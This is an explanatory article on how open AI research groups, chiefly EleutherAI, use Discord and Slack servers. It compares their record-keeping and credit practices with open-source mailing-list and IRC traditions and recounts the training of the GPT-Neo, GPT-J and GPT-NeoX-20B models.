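# Discord and Slack Servers as Places for Open AI Research

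## What are Discord and Slack servers, and how is research done in one?

Discord and Slack are online chat services where a group can have its own set of chat rooms. Since 2020, several groups have used them as their main workplace for research on artificial intelligence (AI). Many members have no employer, university or country in common. They use the chat rooms to propose experiments, post results, argue about what the results mean, and organise the resulting code and papers.

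The best-known example is EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed in July 2020 to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) compared the group's Discord server to a laboratory whose corridors are open to anyone. In most laboratories, by contrast, researchers discuss half-formed ideas, failed experiments and disagreements about method in offices and private email.

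### Servers, channels, threads and roles

A Discord "server" is a community with its own members, rooms and rules. Despite the name, it runs on Discord's computers and has no machine of its own. Slack calls the same thing a "workspace", but "server" can refer to both when the difference doesn't matter.

Conversation in a server takes place in channels, which are named streams of messages on one subject. People write channel names with a hash sign, such as #general for any topic or #interpretability for one field of research. Discord also has voice channels, where members can talk or share a screen, but EleutherAI's researchers worked almost entirely in text.

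A thread is a side conversation, usually attached to one message, where a few people can discuss a detail without filling the channel. Discord describes threads as temporary sub-channels. Everyone who can see a channel can see its public threads, but only invited members and moderators can see a private thread. A thread is archived after a period without messages, and a new message normally restores it. Discord's forum channels contain only threads, each shown as a separate post, much as on older web forums.

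A member's roles determine what they can see and do. A role is a label, such as "moderator", that carries a set of permissions. Every member of a Discord server has the basic role @everyone, and administrators assign others. According to Discord, an administrator makes a channel private by removing @everyone's permission to view it and then granting that permission to chosen roles or people. Viewing a channel and sending messages in it are separate permissions, so a server can let thousands of people read a project's discussion but only a handful write in it. Slack has a similar hierarchy. Moveworks' *About Slack*, a software vendor's guide, lists owners, who create the workspace and set permissions, followed by administrators, members and guests. Slack channels are either visible to the whole workspace or private to the people invited.

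A bot is a program that posts in the chat under its own name. In a research server, it might announce each change to the code or alert people when an experiment crashes. Some bots are now AI systems. For example, Salesforce, which owns Slack, lists its Slackbot as a "personal AI agent" in *Slack Pricing*.

People usually join a server through an invite link, a web address that admits anyone who opens it. Links to Friend Servers, Discord's name for small, private servers, expire after at most 30 days, according to Discord's *Clarifying Server Types*. Discord lets Community Servers, which have tools for managing large groups, use links that never expire. It still classes these servers as invite-only, but a group that posts a permanent link on its website in practice lets anyone join.

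### A platform for games and a platform for offices

A game studio released Discord in 2015 so that players could talk while they played. In June 2020, a month before EleutherAI began, the company announced that it would aim for a general audience. Creating a server is free, and the largest servers have had millions of members. One account works on every server, and many people use a pseudonym. Phang and colleagues thought that the association with games helped their research, because a lighthearted tone made people more willing to share guesses and failed experiments. This was their impression from working at EleutherAI, and they gave no measurements to support it.

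Slack's makers designed it for companies. Slack advertises itself as "the operating system for work", and its help pages are written for people joining colleagues or setting up a workspace for an employer. Each workspace requires a separate account. Salesforce's pricing page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers, so AI researchers may well know Slack from their day jobs.

Slack is priced for companies. As of November 2026, Salesforce charged $8.75 per user per month for the Pro plan and $18 for Business+. A company of 50 people would pay about $440 a month for Pro. An open community of 1,000 would pay $8,750 a month if every member counted as a paying user, even though most of them might only read. Such a community therefore has good reason to limit its membership, stay on Slack's free plan or choose Discord. On the free plan, Slack hides messages after 90 days and permanently deletes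 them after a year.

### Live and delayed at the same time

Messages stay in a channel, so a message may get an answer within seconds from someone online or the next day from someone who was asleep on another continent. That person can read the message in the morning along with any replies, in order. Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an older system, keeps no history unless somebody records it, so anyone who is disconnected misses the conversation.

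Phang and colleagues group Discord chat with "synchronous media" such as video calls, in which everyone is present together, but they also credit it with letting people on opposite sides of the globe work at different times. Slack likewise recommends its channels to people who want to catch up without coordinating schedules.

Members who are online at the same time write short, quick messages that rely on what someone just said, and several conversations may run through one channel at once. Someone who reads those messages eight hours later lacks the context that made them clear. Phang and colleagues admitted that EleutherAI's few general channels could become chaotic, but said the crowding also helped ideas move from one project to another.

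### Three things "open" can mean

People call a server "open" when anyone can join it, read it without an account, or take part in the work. A server can have one of these properties without the others.

The easiest servers to join are what Discord calls Discoverable Servers, which appear in a public directory and need no invite link. Discord counted more than 63,000 of them in its October 2026 announcement *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover*. Each must have at least 1,000 members, be at least eight weeks old and meet requirements on activity and safety. By contrast, BigScience, an international collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, published its model, but its members worked in an invite-only Slack workspace that, according to Phang and colleagues, outsiders had no way to enter.

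When Phang and colleagues called EleutherAI's discussions "publicly accessible and searchable", they meant that anyone who registered with Discord and joined the server could read them and search them there. A web search would not normally find the messages. Discord has begun to change this for Discoverable Servers. From 16 November 2026, each is due to have a public web page, which may carry automatic summaries of conversations. Discord plans to let some individual messages appear on these pages and in search results from mid-December. Keverenge (2026), in *PSA*, reports that the pages will show no usernames and no messages from before the December rollout. More than six years of earlier research talk will therefore stay behind the login. Administrators and members can opt out, and in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other countries, members' messages will not appear word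 for word unless they opt in.

Taking part in the work can be harder than joining a server or reading it. Anyone could enter the Discord server of LAION, a non-profit known for its large public collections of images and captions. But Phang and colleagues report that LAION's researchers made heavy use of private threads and did much of their work in a second, private server until it was ready to show. Phang and colleagues were themselves members of EleutherAI, and were arguing that EleutherAI was the only major laboratory to work mainly in public view. In its server, all but a few administrative channels were open to every member, and a newcomer could offer help on the first day. To run a large experiment, however, members had to request time on the group's shared processors.

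### What the researchers work on

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text and can write sentences or computer code by repeating the prediction. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it predicts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, study it or train it further, which is why open groups care so much about publishing weights.

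A training run is the process that sets the weights. The program takes in a batch of text, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps. Researchers call this error the loss and watch its graph throughout the run. Compute means the processors and processor time the run requires. A small model may need one processor for an evening, while a large model may need hundreds for weeks.

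Interpretability is research into what a model's internal parts represent and do, for example which parts respond when a text switches into French. Alignment is research into making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

Most of the materials in this kind of research are files. A member can post a graph or a link to code or model weights, and a stranger with a suitable computer can repeat the experiment the same night.

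### An invented example

The people and events in this example are invented, but the events loosely follow the order that Phang and colleagues describe for projects at EleutherAI. One person tries something, volunteers join, the project uses shared compute, it may get its own channel, and the members announce their finished work.

Ana, a software engineer, is training a small language model on a public collection of web pages. She posts a graph in the #training channel. The loss falls slowly for 40,000 steps, as it should, then drops sharply for the next 2,000 and climbs back to where it was. Within a minute, someone replies that the measuring code must have a bug. Another member suspects the learning rate, the setting that controls how large each adjustment to the weights is. Ana checks both and finds nothing wrong. Nine hours later Jonas, who lives in another time zone, reads the thread.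 He suggests that this stretch of the data may contain the same pages many times over and that the model has memorized them, but he never returns to the thread.

Wen, a student, tests the idea. She searches that part of the collection, finds several thousand copies of a single website's pages, deletes all but one copy of each and repeats the run on the group's shared processors. With nothing else changed, the plunge disappears. Ana then writes a script that removes repeated pages and adds it to the project's repository, where the group stores its code online with a dated history of every change. A few members open a new channel, repeat Wen's test on models of five sizes and, eight months after the first graph, publish a paper on how repeated text distorts training. Ana, Wen and three others are listed as authors.

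| Step | Where it takes place | Lasting public record? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana posts the odd graph | A channel | No. Members can scroll back to it while the server keeps it |
| Others suggest causes | A thread in that channel | No |
| Wen runs the test | Shared processors, then the channel | Only if she publishes her code and results elsewhere |
| Ana adds the script | A public code repository | Yes, with her name and the date, while the repository stays online |
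| The group publishes the paper | A preprint site or a conference | Yes, with a list of authors |

If the group had used a free Slack workspace, its members could no longer have looked up Ana's graph or Jonas's message by the time they finished the paper. Readers of the paper might see only the right explanation, but the next person with a strange graph might save a week by knowing that Ana had already ruled out a bug and the learning rate.

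Jonas is a harder case. He ran no experiments and drafted none of the paper, but without his one-sentence suggestion the others might have kept looking in the wrong place. His name is in neither the repository nor the paper. Ana may have forgotten who made the suggestion, and an outsider who read it in the channel could have run the test first and published alone.

Groups that do research in chat have to solve two problems that this small project left open. They have to keep a record, so that people who were not in the channel can later find out what the group tried and why it changed its mind. They also have to give some credit to people whose contribution was a message.

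## What had open-source software learned from IRC and mailing lists?

Open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to read and change, had been working with strangers across time zones for decades before EleutherAI opened its server. Most large projects spread the record of their work across several tools. Contributors talked on IRC, made decisions on a mailing list, logged bugs in a tracker and kept the code under version control.

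A mailing list forwards each email to every subscriber, and open-source lists usually copy it to a public web archive. A bug tracker gives each reported fault a number and its own page for discussion. Version control software keeps a dated history of changes to a repository.

Suppose a mail program crashes whenever someone opens a certain kind of attachment. A user asks about it in the project's IRC channel, and a developer who is online finds the faulty lines within minutes. The developer files a bug report so that people who were offline can see the problem. If the fix would stop the program from opening some older attachments, the developer also emails the list and gives others a few days to object. The developer then commits the fix to version control and includes the bug's number in the commit message. Even if nobody saved the chat, a later reader can use that number to get from the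 changed code to the bug report, and from there to the discussion on the list.

In *Studying the Use of Developer IRC Meetings in Open Source Projects*, Shihab, Jiang and Hassan (2009) found that developers continued IRC discussions on the mailing list or in the bug tracker. They also brought arguments from the list into IRC to settle them live.

### Logs and minutes

IRC doesn't save conversations, so projects that wanted a record had to make their own. The simplest method was to leave a bot in the channel to copy every line to a file. The OpenStack project, which makes software for running data centres, has used such a bot and published the logs on the web, as OpenStack's *IRC Services* explains. But a full log includes every greeting and joke, so a reader may have to go through hours of talk to find one decision.

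Many projects therefore held scheduled meetings in IRC and used a bot to take minutes. The best-known was MeetBot, which Debian's developers based on an earlier bot from Ubuntu. According to the MeetBot manual, whoever types #startmeeting becomes the chair. The chair types #topic to open each subject and #agreed to record what the group agrees on, and participants type #info to add a note to the minutes. After #endmeeting, the bot posts links to the minutes in the channel, according to the Linux Foundation's *MeetBot Guide*. OpenStack's version also let people vote and change their votes until voting closed.

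The minutes are short because people decide during the meeting what is worth keeping. Their quality depends on the chair, since an agreement that nobody marks appears only in the full log. When Fedora, another Linux project, adopted MeetBot in July 2009, Stanley (2009), in *New meeting logging facility available*, asked all Fedora teams to use it so that the logs would share one format. Somebody also has to keep the bot running. According to the wiki of Mageia, a smaller Linux project, its meeting bot was no longer working in 2024.

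### Apache's rule

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, made the division between talk and decisions a rule. Its members have a saying, "If it isn't on the mailing list, it didn't happen." According to the Apache Incubator, the programme that prepares new projects to join, projects make decisions only on public email lists. If a committee decides something elsewhere, it has to bring the decision back to the list. An older Incubator page listed IRC, instant messages and private email as places where projects could not make decisions, and the current page adds Slack.

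People can still chat as much as they like. The Apache Software Foundation's *How to use mailing lists and other communication tools responsibly* sets out what each tool is for:

| Tool | Main use | Can a project decide there? | Should someone report back to the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailing lists | Discussion, votes and records | Yes | Not needed |
| GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a code repository | Questions and early design ideas | No | Yes |
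| Chat, such as Slack or Matrix | Quick coordination and questions | No | Yes |
| Video meetings | Planning and live updates | No | Yes |
| Private messages | Mentoring and sensitive matters | No | Where appropriate |

Apache's first reason is time zones, since a live discussion excludes anyone who is asleep or at work, even if the channel is public. Under Apache's policy, a vote on releasing new software should stay open for at least 72 hours. A project can hold a shorter vote, for example to fix a dangerous security hole, but it has to explain why and tell the foundation's board.

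The rule also helps newcomers. Anyone with an email address can join a list, and someone who arrives years later can search the archive to learn why the project works as it does. The Apache Incubator adds that most subscribers never post, but some know a related field well and speak up when it comes up. If developers settle a design in a side channel, they lose the chance to hear from these subscribers.

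The third reason is accountability. On a public list, people attach their names to their opinions, and rude or careless behaviour can damage their reputations. The foundation's board and the mentors of new projects can check how a project reached a decision. Apache allows private lists for a few subjects, such as security problems and discussions about individuals.

The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Communities Learn to Govern Themselves* includes a teaching example in which some developers agree in a public GitHub issue to change how other programs connect to their software, and merge the new code. A week later, a mentor notices that nobody mentioned it on the mailing list. Other contributors had never seen the discussion and felt excluded. They could have read it, but they had no reason to look there. Apache's rule gives everyone one known place to check.

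The report to the list also needs enough detail for people who were absent to disagree. A lesson from the Apache Incubator, written as instructions for an AI tutor, has learners write up a video call that three project members missed. A summary that gives the result without the reasoning fails the exercise, because the three absent members could learn what the others wanted but couldn't judge whether the others were right.

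Apache's members disagree about whether projects must still do all this by email. On a wiki page of the Apache Software Foundation, Volkan Yazici proposed letting projects use any free chat service if they copied the conversations to an archive that Apache controls. Keith McKenna replied that any tool must work for people with slow or unreliable internet. Under the page's draft requirements, Apache must be able to host the archive without relying on a vendor, anyone must be able to read and search it in a browser without accepting a company's terms, and its web addresses must be permanent. A Discord server that requires an account to read would not qualify as the archive.

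### Who talked, and where

Apache bases the rule on long experience, but its guides include no measurements of whether it works. Researchers have measured some of the habits that led to the rule.

Shihab and colleagues studied the logs of 167 IRC meetings held between 2004 and 2008 by the GTK+ (a library for building windows and buttons) and Evolution (a mail program) projects. The logs held 26,640 messages from 218 people. Anyone could attend, but the most active fifth of participants in each year wrote about 80% of the messages in GTK+'s meetings and 83% in Evolution's. In 2008, 60% of GTK+'s most active group belonged to its official core team, so some of the most active participants were from outside the team.

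The researchers then checked whether the same people stayed active from year to year. They represented each year as a vector of each person's share of the messages and calculated the cosine of the angle between consecutive years' vectors. A result of 1 means the pattern stayed the same, and 0 means it changed completely. GTK+'s most active group averaged 0.81, and everyone else 0.21. A stable core ran the meetings while others came and went, which makes a written record more useful to the temporary participants.

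Two projects are a small sample, and both were unusual in keeping logs at all. Evolution's logs for 2006 were missing. The logs also left out private messages, and one participant appeared under five nicknames. The researchers matched most nicknames to people automatically but had to match some by hand. Anyone who wants to credit a remark in an old log may also have to work out who was behind a nickname.

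In *Communication in Open-Source Projects*, Käfer, Graziotin and colleagues (2018) examined which communication channels projects offered. They randomly sampled 400 projects on GitHub, a code-hosting website. Each had been active in the first half of 2017 and had at least 10 contributors and 20 recorded changes. A program searched the projects' descriptions, introductory pages and wikis for links to communication channels. It found newer chat services such as Gitter and Slack in 13.25% of the projects, mailing lists in 7.2%, and no channel of any kind in more than half.

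Käfer and colleagues concluded that chat was replacing mailing lists. Their figures describe a single period, though, and a young project may have chosen Gitter without ever having had a list. Their program also missed 14% of the channels that a human reader found and had a false positive rate of 18%. *The OCEAN mailing list data set* (2022) provides better evidence of a decline over time. It collects the list archives of major open-source projects and reports that their use of lists as the main channel fell steadily over roughly a decade. A project that moves from a list to chat also loses the public archive that the list provided, unless someone builds another.

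### Leaving Mozilla's IRC and Freenode

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had run its own IRC network since the late 1990s. In April 2019 Mike Hoye, who led the search for a replacement, announced that Mozilla would close the network. *Synchronous Text* (Bjarnason, 2019) quotes him calling IRC "an ongoing source of abuse and harassment" for many colleagues and an unnecessary technical barrier for newcomers. Mozilla could not make the open channels safe, so some people were kept out.

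After almost a year of consultation and testing, Mozilla chose Matrix, an open standard for chat that lets servers run by different organisations exchange messages. Hoye cited Matrix's tools for reporting abuse and the support of Mozilla's accessibility team. Mozilla had reportedly ruled out Discord over privacy and because it worked poorly with other systems. Mozilla switched off the old network on 2 March 2020.

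Projects that had relied on the network had to move their tools as well as their conversations. When Josh (2019) asked fellow developers of Servo, a browser engine, where they should go, he had to account for bots that collected progress reports and saved messages for people who were offline. The Rust programming language project had already moved most of its chat to Discord or Zulip, and its library team now followed.

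People left Freenode, then a popular IRC network for open-source projects, much more suddenly. In 2017, its domain name and other assets had passed to a company controlled by the entrepreneur Andrew Lee. According to Libera Chat, the network that former staff founded, the volunteers who ran Freenode had assurances that the new owners would not interfere. They said this changed in early 2021, with unexplained advertising and changes to the network. Many of them resigned that May. Lee denied their account, said he had given Freenode millions of dollars, and accused the staff of trying to take over the network themselves.

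Freenode's former staff opened Libera Chat on 19 May 2021 under a Swedish non-profit association. The code-hosting service SourceHut (2021) moved its five channels there the same day. A week later, Freenode's new managers took over several hundred channels belonging to open-source projects, citing policy violations. Libera Chat had about 50,000 users after little more than a month. Some people worried that their communities would split. Jens (2021), writing on a mailing list for the Haskell programming language, thought that having half the people on each network would be the worst outcome.

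SourceHut could leave in a day because IRC is an open standard. Anyone can run a network, and users could keep their chat program and type in a new address. The projects' code, bug reports and list archives were on other systems, so a dispute over the chat network did not put them at risk. Only Discord runs Discord servers, so if a community leaves, its members need accounts on another service and somebody has to export the old messages.

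Some projects adopted Discord but still used separate tools for the jobs of IRC and mailing lists. In November 2019, Chandler Carruth set up a Discord server for LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, to serve the same purpose as IRC. His announcement, quoted in a reply by Qiu (2020) in *Moving toward Discord and Discourse for LLVM's discussions*, also introduced a web forum to do the job of the mailing lists. EleutherAI, which formed eight months later, used Discord for both purposes.

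### Does EleutherAI's comparison with Linux hold?

Phang and colleagues compared the way EleutherAI works to the way Linux is developed. They argued that open projects have built-in quality control because anyone can comment on the ideas, code and papers. They quoted Eric Raymond's book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond meant that if enough people look at a program, the cause of any fault will be obvious to one of them.

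The comparison with open-source software works well for code. A stranger can download a program, reproduce a bug on an ordinary computer and propose a fix of a few lines. Others can test the fix and undo it if it causes trouble, and version control keeps the history. Much of EleutherAI's work is code of this kind, including its programs for training and testing language models.

It also works for experiments that need little computing power. Phang and colleagues gave the example of VQGAN-CLIP, a method for making images from written descriptions. Its developers shared it as a notebook, a document of code that people can run in a web browser, and others produced many variants and improvements. Each person could try an idea and see the picture without asking for time on a large cluster.

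A bug in a large training run can be hard to fix even when it is easy to find. Suppose a model has been training on 500 processors for ten days when a reader of the channel notices that the program has been feeding it damaged text. The reader has found the bug easily, as Raymond would predict, but the team must either throw away ten days of expensive computing or carry on with a flawed model. Few of the people watching have enough compute to find out how much the damage matters, so they have to trust the team's judgement. More readers would have helped most before the run began, while the team was still checking the code and testing it on small models.

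A training team's code repository might hold the program and its settings, but the reasons for what the team did next would be in the chat unless someone wrote them down. A Linux developer who makes a bad change can usually point to the change and the discussion around it. A training team has to log its restarts, hardware failures and changes of plan to give outsiders a comparable record.

Interpretations are even harder to check by adding readers. If part of a model responds strongly to French sentences, one member might think that it detects French, and another that it detects accented letters. When both explanations fit the examples in the channel, no automatic test will show which is wrong. Extra readers can usefully suggest more explanations, but somebody has to design an experiment to distinguish them, such as trying French text without accents. As with Ana's strange graph, the rejected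 explanations may be recorded only in the chat.

The number of people in a server is also a poor measure of how many are checking the work. If research channels resemble the IRC meetings that Shihab and colleagues studied, a small group does most of the talking. Phang and colleagues reported lively discussion and useful suggestions from visitors but did not measure how many errors those visitors caught.

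EleutherAI also relied on chat history more than Apache would. Its members thought newcomers could catch up by reading old Discord conversations. But a newcomer has to find the right messages and work out which of several suggestions the group accepted. Apache's developers have to write down what was decided and send it to the mailing list. EleutherAI had no general rule like this, although its members published some findings on the group's blog when they did not plan to write a paper.

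## How did EleutherAI's Discord turn conversation into trained language models?

EleutherAI began as a joke on TPU Podcast, Shawn Presser's machine learning Discord server. By the summer of 2020, OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-3 but had not released the weights, and outsiders could use the model only through a commercial service. Members of the server were talking about how much fun it would be to build an open version. The Open Source Initiative's podcast episode *When hackers take on AI* quotes Connor Leahy's joking suggestion, "Hey guys, let's give OpenAI a run for their money". A member called bmk replied, "this but unironically."

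Leahy had some reason to think it possible. As a computer science student in Munich, he had already tried to reproduce GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, on borrowed tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had no funding, but that the staff of Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud programme usually gave him what he asked for when he ran short of compute. He still had access to the programme in July 2020.

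The newcomers soon filled Presser's channels with their plans, so Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black opened their own server, LibreAI. Sources give both 3 July and 7 July 2020 as the founding date. In its first retrospective, published on 7 July 2021, EleutherAI wrote that the LibreAI server had opened exactly one year earlier. The 3 July date may refer to the conversation on Presser's server.

Later that month the members looked for a better name. A user called goolulusaurs suggested one based on *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty. Few people voted, and Leahy announced the choice himself. In the same message, he warned members to save anything they wanted from a channel he was about to delete. The retrospective reproduces his message, but the channel's name appears only as "#deleted-channel".

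Connor Leahy later described EleutherAI as a decentralised research collective, "in other words, a glorified chat server," in The Jim Rutt Show episode *Connor Leahy on Deep Learning*.

### How a project developed

After two years of working this way, Phang and colleagues wrote that a project usually started as a reaction to something, such as a new paper or a question left over from earlier work. On 19 July 2021, for example, OpenAI released several image models that could draw only the kinds of objects they had been trained on. Within six days, a member called RiversHaveWings had made them draw from written descriptions by combining them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption.

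One person usually ran the first experiments alone, and these could be very small. In the #art channel, for example, a member called jbuster noticed that adding "3d render" to a description improved the picture, and guessed that "unreal engine", the name of a program for making video games, would also work. It did, and other members began using the trick.

If an idea attracted enough interest, its author recruited helpers. EleutherAI had no formal membership, so anyone who did some work was a participant. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing data. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started as a silent reader, and within about five months he was helping to develop training software, writing papers and maintaining the website. Phang and colleagues also saw people with almost no background in computer science lead projects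 within weeks. But they found volunteers hard to keep. Some gradually lost interest, and others delivered their work late or never.

Once the helpers worked out what an experiment required, they could ask for a share of EleutherAI's compute, usually time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most laboratories use for training. Companies lent most of the hardware for the group's large models, so the size of those models depended on sponsors as well as members. Phang and colleagues thanked Google's TPU programme, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, the image-model company Stability AI, the file archive The Eye and the investor Nat Friedman.

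A project with a lot to discuss might get its own channel. Phang and colleagues compared these channels to informal newsletters, since members who were not involved could drop in to read the latest results and sometimes offered to help. When the work was finished, the organisers announced it to the whole server, often with an @everyone tag, which can notify all members. When Ben Wang announced the model GPT-J in June 2021, he linked to the code, a notebook, a web demonstration and a blog post, and directed questions to a new #gpt-j channel.

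Projects often did not follow this order. The #gpt-j channel, for instance, opened after the model had finished training. In January 2021, Stella Biderman, who helped lead EleutherAI's work, announced in an @everyone message that another model had a sponsor. Its code was still unfinished, and she invited readers to join the project.

### Borrowed TPUs and the first models

The group's first large project was GPT-Neo, an attempt to build models like GPT-3 on Google's TPUs. At the time, this meant using Google's TensorFlow library. The planned models were too large for one chip, so the volunteers also needed Mesh TensorFlow, a less common library that divides a model among many chips.

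Much of the work was debugging, and members posted their findings in the chat as they went. Black complained that two functions with almost the same name did different things. bmk discovered that a program stopped crashing if it loaded one library before the others, and that the crash happened in only one Python installation. The volunteers found the official documentation frustrating and had to work out many such details themselves.

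The volunteers also worked out that borrowed TPUs would not be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or weights. Leahy's team told VentureBeat in early 2021 that this would take more than two years, even with Google's generous allowance. With the TPUs they had, the volunteers trained models of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and then, in their own words, "promptly forgot about them".

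The weights stayed in storage for several months. The team saw them as practice for something much larger and was more concerned with the faults in the code. Black announced the release on 21 March 2021. *Wired* ran an article about the models, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The reaction surprised the volunteers, who had misjudged which of their results outsiders would find useful. EleutherAI's *Training LLMs* now lists the Mesh TensorFlow code as retired.

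### The Pile

A language model also needs a large amount of text. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's training data, and EleutherAI's members disliked the quality of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that most developers relied on. They spent months assembling their own dataset and released it on New Year's Day with a paper describing it, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021).

The Pile contains 825 gibibytes (GiB) of text in 22 parts. Some sources give the same size as 886 gigabytes (GB). The largest part, at 227 GiB, is a filtered selection from Common Crawl. Others contain medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and books. Another is 5.5 GiB of public IRC logs from the Ubuntu project, covering 2004 to 2020, so EleutherAI's models learned partly from conversations on an open chat system older than Discord.

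The Pile suited volunteers because one person could prepare the patents without waiting for another to finish the court opinions. Gao led the project, wrote most of the central code and processed four parts. Biderman coordinated the work and led the data analysis. Travis Hoppe processed four parts, including the court opinions and philosophy papers. Golding removed duplicates, and Presser prepared a collection of unpublished books. The paper has twelve authors. Google provided the compute for testing the dataset, and OpenAI gave the group free credits to test GPT-3 on it.

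The members also had to decide what to leave out. They rejected the historical record of the US Congress because it contained a large amount of extremely racist material. They collected and processed stories from an erotic fiction website but later dropped them, partly because of racial stereotypes.

Gao and colleagues kept some material that later caused trouble. They checked whether each part of the dataset complied with its source website's terms and had the authors' consent, and judged that five parts met neither condition. One of these was Books3, about 101 GiB of books copied from a private file-sharing site. They argued that US law allowed their use of copyrighted text, and published their assessment of each part so that others could exclude what they didn't want.

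### GPUs in exchange for weights

CoreWeave, then a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out processors, approached EleutherAI in late 2020. On 2 January 2021, Biderman explained the deal to the server's members, saying that neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", try to produce a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use.

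EleutherAI had already planned to publish the weights and make a smaller version, so the terms barely changed its plans. CoreWeave would get a model that customers could run on its machines. Leahy told VentureBeat that the full model might be ready by August 2021.

A worldwide shortage of GPUs delayed the hardware. While members waited, they used their spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Ben Wang wrote new training software using JAX, a Google library that the group had much less trouble with than Mesh TensorFlow. According to InfoQ (2021), training took about five weeks, and the model was about as accurate as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. EleutherAI thanked Google for the compute in the model's documentation.

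Google was lending chips to EleutherAI's volunteers, who gave away a rival to commercial models. In *Import AI 253*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wondered who at Google was providing the compute and what they thought of the project (Clark, 2021).

| Model | Parameters | Release | Compute from | Main developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | March 2021 | Google (TPUs) | Black, Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy, Biderman |
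| GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 | Google (TPUs) | Ben Wang, Aran Komatsuzaki |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | February 2022 | CoreWeave (GPUs) | Black, Biderman and 15 others |

### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's cluster of 12 servers, each with eight GPUs, was ready in the second half of 2021. The paper on the model, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), reports 1,830 hours of training, plus the equivalent of 920 hours of tests and preparation. Across all 96 GPUs, this comes to 264,000 GPU-hours. Even at an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, the volunteers would have had to raise $264,000 for a single model.

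According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the team spent two weeks getting the new machines to communicate properly, made its final checks and started the training run when nobody objected. The retrospective mentions no vote or waiting period like those Apache requires for releases.

The team wanted to keep every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, but had overlooked that the disk was too small. After a long discussion, the members decided to move old checkpoints to another disk by hand rather than interrupt the run. They forgot more than once, and each time the run crashed.

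Anyone could watch the run because the team had left its graphs on a public web page. Members told nobody about the page, to see who would find it. As far as they know, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, whom everyone ignored. Other 4chan users rediscovered the page more than a week later, on 18 November 2021, and people began asking about the model. Like the GitHub issue in Apache's example, the page was public but easy to miss.

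The run also contained a bug that could not be fixed without restarting training, which is one way the comparison with Linux is imperfect. Each layer of the network rescales numbers to keep them in a manageable range. The team meant two calculations to share one rescaling step, but the code gave each its own. By the time anyone noticed, the run had gone too far to restart. Black and colleagues later tested the difference on small models, found no effect on performance and reported the mistake in their paper.

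EleutherAI had intended to release the model at the end of 2021, but the loss was still falling when training reached the end of the Pile, so the team started a second pass through the data. The team stopped training in late January. The retrospective puts the total at about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the paper's figures of 150,000 steps and about 3.15 million tokens per step give more than 470 billion. The retrospective calls the stopping point a lucky accident because DeepMind researchers soon recommended a similar ratio of training text to model size.

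On 2 February 2022, Black announced the model to everyone on the server and promised the weights and a technical paper for 9 February. The group had usually avoided deadlines, but now that it had a public one, members spent the week rushing to test and write, and they met the deadline with a draft of the paper.

The announcement understated GPT-NeoX-20B's test results, making it look worse on average than FairSeq 13B, a smaller public model from researchers at Meta. The team then found that a bug in the code for combining the model's files had lowered the scores. In the paper's corrected results, GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq on 22 of 32 tests, worse on four and about the same on six. A year later, members were still answering questions from people who remembered the first results.

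In its release post, EleutherAI (2022) said it was delaying the public download by seven days to thank "our generous compute donors". During that week, customers could use the model through GooseAI, a paid service that CoreWeave (2022) launched on the day of the post as a joint venture with Anlatan, the company behind the writing service NovelAI. The name came from the Discord server, where bmk had announced the previous April that EleutherAI was rebranding as GooseAI. EleutherAI and CoreWeave did not pay each other, but CoreWeave gained a new product and a week's head start, neither of which Biderman's summary of the deal had mentioned.

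GPT-NeoX-20B was then the largest language model of its type that anyone could download. It was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI never trained the full-sized replica it had set out to build. By the end of 2022, other groups had released larger models, including one as large as GPT-3, and GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two others for sixth largest.

### Why the volunteers formed an institute

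After the release, EleutherAI became so quiet that its members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Several leaders had taken jobs elsewhere, and many who remained were working on projects organised by other groups. With less research happening in the server, people had less reason to visit, so they took their own work elsewhere too.

The volunteers' success had made them attractive to employers. Ben Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of the people who had experience generating images from text. Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. Leahy had also concluded that volunteers would work hard on problems they enjoyed, but that he couldn't get them to do the boring parts without pay.

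Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning a reorganisation. She thought people came to the server because they could watch researchers at work and talk to them, so she first set out to bring active projects back into its channels. She opened #interpretability-over-time for Pythia, a set of models for studying how language models change during training. She also persuaded Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run projects in the server, and helped contributors find funding to work part-time. Stability AI supported the effort, and activity recovered.

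This recovery is weak evidence for Biderman's theory because the open channels and the money arrived at the same time, so the members might have returned for either reason.

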